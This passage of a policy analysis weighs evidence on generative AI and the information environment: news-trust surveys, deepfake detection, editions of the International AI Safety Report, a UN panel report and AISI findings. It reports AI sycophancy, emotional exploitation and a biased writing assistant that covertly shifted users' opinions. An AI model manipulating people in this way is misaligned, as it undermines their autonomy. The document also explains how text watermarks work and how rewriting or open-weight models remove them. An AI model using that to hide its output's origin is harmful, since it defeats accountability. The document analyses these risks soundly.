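| Year | Trust most news most of the time | Sometimes or often avoid news |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 42% | 32% |
| 2022 | 42% | 38% |
| 2023 | 40% | 36% |
| 2024 | 40% | 39% |
| 2025 | 40% | 40% |

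The institute surveys people early in the year, so the 2023 figures date from about two months after ChatGPT's release. Trust then stayed at 40% while AI tools spread rapidly. In the UK, trust fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, then rose to 35% in 2025. Most of the decline therefore came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

The rise in news avoidance since 2023 looks more like a continuing trend than a break. Avoidance rose by four points between 2023 and 2025, but it had already risen by six points between 2019 and 2022, and the 2025 figure is only two points above the 2022 figure.

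These results do not rule out an effect from AI. Chatbots became available across much of the world at about the same time, which leaves no obvious group of unaffected countries for comparison. A pandemic, wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and a series of bitter elections could also have changed how people felt about the news, so AI might have lowered trust while something else raised it. The list of countries surveyed has changed too, which can shift the average slightly. A general question about trust also does not measure whether people believe a particular true report, and the German experiment shows that trust and readership can move in opposite directions.

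### Evidence on overload

Hardly any research directly tests the UK government's claim about information saturation. A direct test would vary how much synthetic content people see and measure whether they stop reading or checking. The experiments above instead vary warnings, labels, arguments or a text's author.

Of the surveys, the Reuters Institute's comes closest to measuring overload from AI-generated content. In 2024, 39% of respondents said they felt worn out by the amount of news, up from 28% in 2019. This supports the view that overload is real and growing, but the question covered all news, and the institute did not ask how much of the fatigue came from AI.

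Research on deepfake detection also provides indirect evidence. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva recreated some of the conditions in which people normally watch videos online. Viewers became worse at spotting deepfakes when their attention was divided, when a clip appeared only briefly, when video quality was low, or when deepfakes were rare. A person scrolling through a crowded feed will therefore probably miss more fakes than the laboratory figures suggest, but missing fakes is not the same as ignoring information altogether.

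## How official assessments have changed since 2023

Since 2023, official assessments have mostly treated the degradation of the information environment as a problem of deliberate manipulation. They report that AI can persuade people, but most have found little evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside experiments. They have covered information overload and the finances of news organisations much less, though both were among the UK government's original concerns.

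### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a review of existing research that countries agreed at Bletchley Park to support. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report contains no policy recommendations. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), involved 75 experts, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), involved 96. The second full edition (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) involved more than 100.

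| Edition | Main heading for this risk | Real-world impact | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Malicious use: disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Not well understood | People might come to trust any information less |
| January 2025 | Malicious use: manipulation of public opinion | No scientific consensus | Distrust might spread, or society might adapt |
| February 2026 | Malicious use: influence and manipulation | Limited systematic evidence that manipulation is widespread or effective | One sentence on possible erosion |

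In the interim edition, Bengio's team defined disinformation as false information created or spread to mislead. In one sentence, the team also made a broader claim, that the public could grow more distrustful of information in general as AI-generated messages spread, whether those messages are true, deliberately false or mistaken. This claim is almost the same as the UK government's claim about trust, and it doesn't require anyone to act maliciously. The team gave no measurements to support it. The team also reported two reasons for doubt about disinformation campaigns: distributing fake content may be harder than making it, and crude edits made without advanced AI may do as much harm as deepfakes.

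In January 2025, Bengio's team showed how thin the evidence was by citing a systematic review of research on fake news, in which only 8 of 99 studies had tried to measure direct impacts. Those eight generally found that fake news reached few people, mostly in particular groups. The other 91 did not try to measure direct impacts, so they are not evidence that there were none. The review also covered fake news in general, not just fake news made with AI. The team also diagrammed the steps between an attempt at manipulation and an effect on society, and found strong evidence that AI could produce the content but sparse evidence for the later steps. It attributed the sparse evidence to gaps in research and did not treat it as proof that campaigns fail.

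Other claims in the same edition had weaker support. It cited Ofcom's finding that 43% of people said they had seen a deepfake as evidence that AI-generated content was common online, although this is a poor measure of exposure. It also described an experiment in which participants rated AI-written fake news as about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news, but shared both at similar rates of about 12%. The researchers concluded that either kind "can easily go viral". The result does suggest that AI authorship does little to reduce sharing, but sharing in an experiment does not show that a story would spread widely.

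The 2025 edition also allowed for a more optimistic outcome, in which people change how they judge a source's credibility, as they did after image-editing software arrived. It did not estimate how long this would take. The idea is plausible and fits the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, in which worried readers turned to a newspaper they already knew. But people can only rely on trustworthy publishers if those publishers survive, so the loss of readers to AI search could make adapting harder.

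In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They found limited systematic evidence that real-world AI manipulation was widespread, or effective compared with human-made content. One reason was that AI content made up roughly 1% of flagged misinformation. They also wrote that effects might be smaller in real life than in experiments because distributing a message often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose from being wrong, and they hear competing views.

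Researchers had also turned from studying misleading content broadcast to large audiences to studying sycophancy and emotional exploitation in private conversations, because many more people were using chatbots. The number of people using ChatGPT each week had risen from 200 million to 700 million in a year, and tens of millions used AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships.

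The information environment reappears in the 2026 edition, in a section on human autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and act on them. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated information could degrade the quality of what people learn and of the information institutions use to make decisions about them. This concern is close to the UK government's in 2023, and it applies even when no one intends to deceive. Bengio and colleagues also noted that AI can make medicine and science easier to understand.

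One experiment in the 2026 edition shows how such an effect could arise. A biased AI system made suggestions while 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes. Their opinions moved 13 percentage points towards the AI's position, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. The researchers chose that bias, but an ordinary writing assistant could have one its developer did not intend.

### From societal harm to misuse

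The UK government had discussed unintentional degradation separately from misuse, but the first two editions of the Safety Report did not separate the two. Their chapters on systemic risks, which arise from widespread use of AI, covered labour markets, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, but had no section on the information environment. No edition has had a section on information saturation or on damage to news organisations.

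The focus on misuse came with better evidence. Manipulation is well suited to experiments because researchers can show people AI-written and human-written messages and compare the effects on their beliefs. The 2026 edition includes a trial with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21 percentage points and real covert propaganda by 23. It also cites an estimate that models become about 1.8 points more persuasive with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

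Damage to news organisations is harder to study in this way because it happens slowly and may involve no false messages. The damage also depends more on how many people use AI than on how capable the best models are. A search engine can draw readers away from news sites with a fairly ordinary model, so there is good reason to leave the subject out of a review of frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues said they meant their work to complement broader assessments, including one by the United Nations.

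The 2026 edition's finding on manipulation covers only part of the information environment, so a minister who read only that edition might be wrongly reassured about the rest. Even if manipulation is rare, local newspapers could close and readers could give up trying to check what they read.

### The UN panel and the AI Security Institute

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July. According to a United Nations press release, the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so its report is not a fully independent check on the Safety Report.

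The panel uses much stronger language than the Safety Report. It warns that AI "can erode the shared reality" and describes three ways this could happen. People may gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which the panel calls epistemic erosion. Dishonest people may benefit from the liar's dividend. Finally, AI-generated content may create a "synthetic consensus", the false appearance that many people agree. This last idea helps explain the concern about realistic bots in Annex B, since fake accounts can mislead people about public opinion without making any false factual claims.

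The panel refers to documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections, but its own account of those cases is much more cautious and does not fully support that wording. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, or about two per country. In one case, callers used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to urge people not to vote in a primary. The panel also discusses Romania, whose Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, but that dispute was partly about whether a platform had promoted one candidate. None of these examples includes a measured effect on votes.

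Later in the same report, the United Nations panel acknowledges that the path from individual use of AI to society-wide effects "remains poorly understood". This statement summarizes the evidence better than the panel's warning about shared reality does.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also does little to fill the gap left by the Safety Report. It says in one sentence that AI may affect the finances of journalism, and its two sections on information do not discuss overload. Its provisional list of topics for future briefs includes child safety, the environment and financial markets, but not news. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

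The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helps to run the Safety Report, reached a more reassuring conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote that models were becoming more persuasive but that this had not yet increased belief in misinformation in the real world. Its evidence included a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, in which 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

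AISI's other main evidence was its finding that chatbots informed people roughly as well as web search did. Both results concern people who choose to ask a chatbot a question, so they are weak evidence about people who come across a fake video while scrolling or read an invented detail in a local newspaper. AISI called the effect of AI on belief in misinformation an open question because some other studies had found larger effects.

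The information environment is also a low priority in AISI's work on societal resilience. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The information ecosystem is among the other risks that the institute is "interested in monitoring". One of its criteria for choosing priorities was whether it could feasibly track a harm. This is a sensible way to use limited resources, but it can discourage data collection on harms for which data is already scarce.

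### Watermarks and provenance records

In 2023, the UK government did not consider watermarks fully reliable, and later assessments have largely agreed.

One way to watermark text is to give the model a slight preference for certain words. Before the model chooses each word, a secret key divides its vocabulary into two halves, and the model favours one of them. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In a human text of 200 words, about 100 will be favoured by chance. If the watermark raises the share to 70%, an AI text of the same length will have about 140, which human texts almost never reach.

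If someone rewrites half of the AI text, the count of favoured words falls to about 120. A detector set to catch the rewritten text would wrongly flag roughly 3 in 1,000 human texts, because that many would reach 120 by chance. Short posts are even harder to classify. A watermarked post of 20 words would have about 14 favoured words, but nearly 6% of human posts of that length would have at least 14 by chance.

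A provenance record is signed data that a camera or AI tool attaches to a file. Software can later check whether the signature is valid and the file unchanged. But a screenshot does not preserve the record, and a missing record proves nothing as long as most genuine files lack one. Even a valid record shows only where a file came from. For example, a camera could sign a photograph of a deepfake displayed on a screen.

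The Safety Report's judgement of watermarks has changed only slightly. The 2024 edition said that moderately skilled people could get around them and that a perfect defence was probably impossible, although watermarks might deter less skilled users. The 2025 edition added concerns that people could trick watermark detectors and that companies or governments could use watermarks to track users.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues called watermarks promising but said that skilled people could still remove them, especially with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A person who controls the model can turn the watermark off. That model need not be much worse than a closed one, since AISI estimated that open language models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Detection software is not a dependable substitute. One study in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues found that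 deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual tests.

The 2026 edition is more hopeful about combining several methods. A developer could log everything its model produces and compare suspicious files with the log, although this would raise privacy concerns and be difficult at scale. Camera makers could also sign genuine recordings. That would help more with the liar's dividend than marking AI output, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a signed video. However, real but unsigned footage from an older phone might become easier to dismiss.

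The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market. The Act also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI, and the law may do little to change this because many of their articles could qualify for that exception.

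Marking also works only if the mark survives uploading and the platform shows it to viewers. Even then, Bengio and colleagues found that labelling content as AI-generated had not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Marks are more likely to help a journalist or a court trace a disputed file than to protect someone who sees it briefly in a feed.
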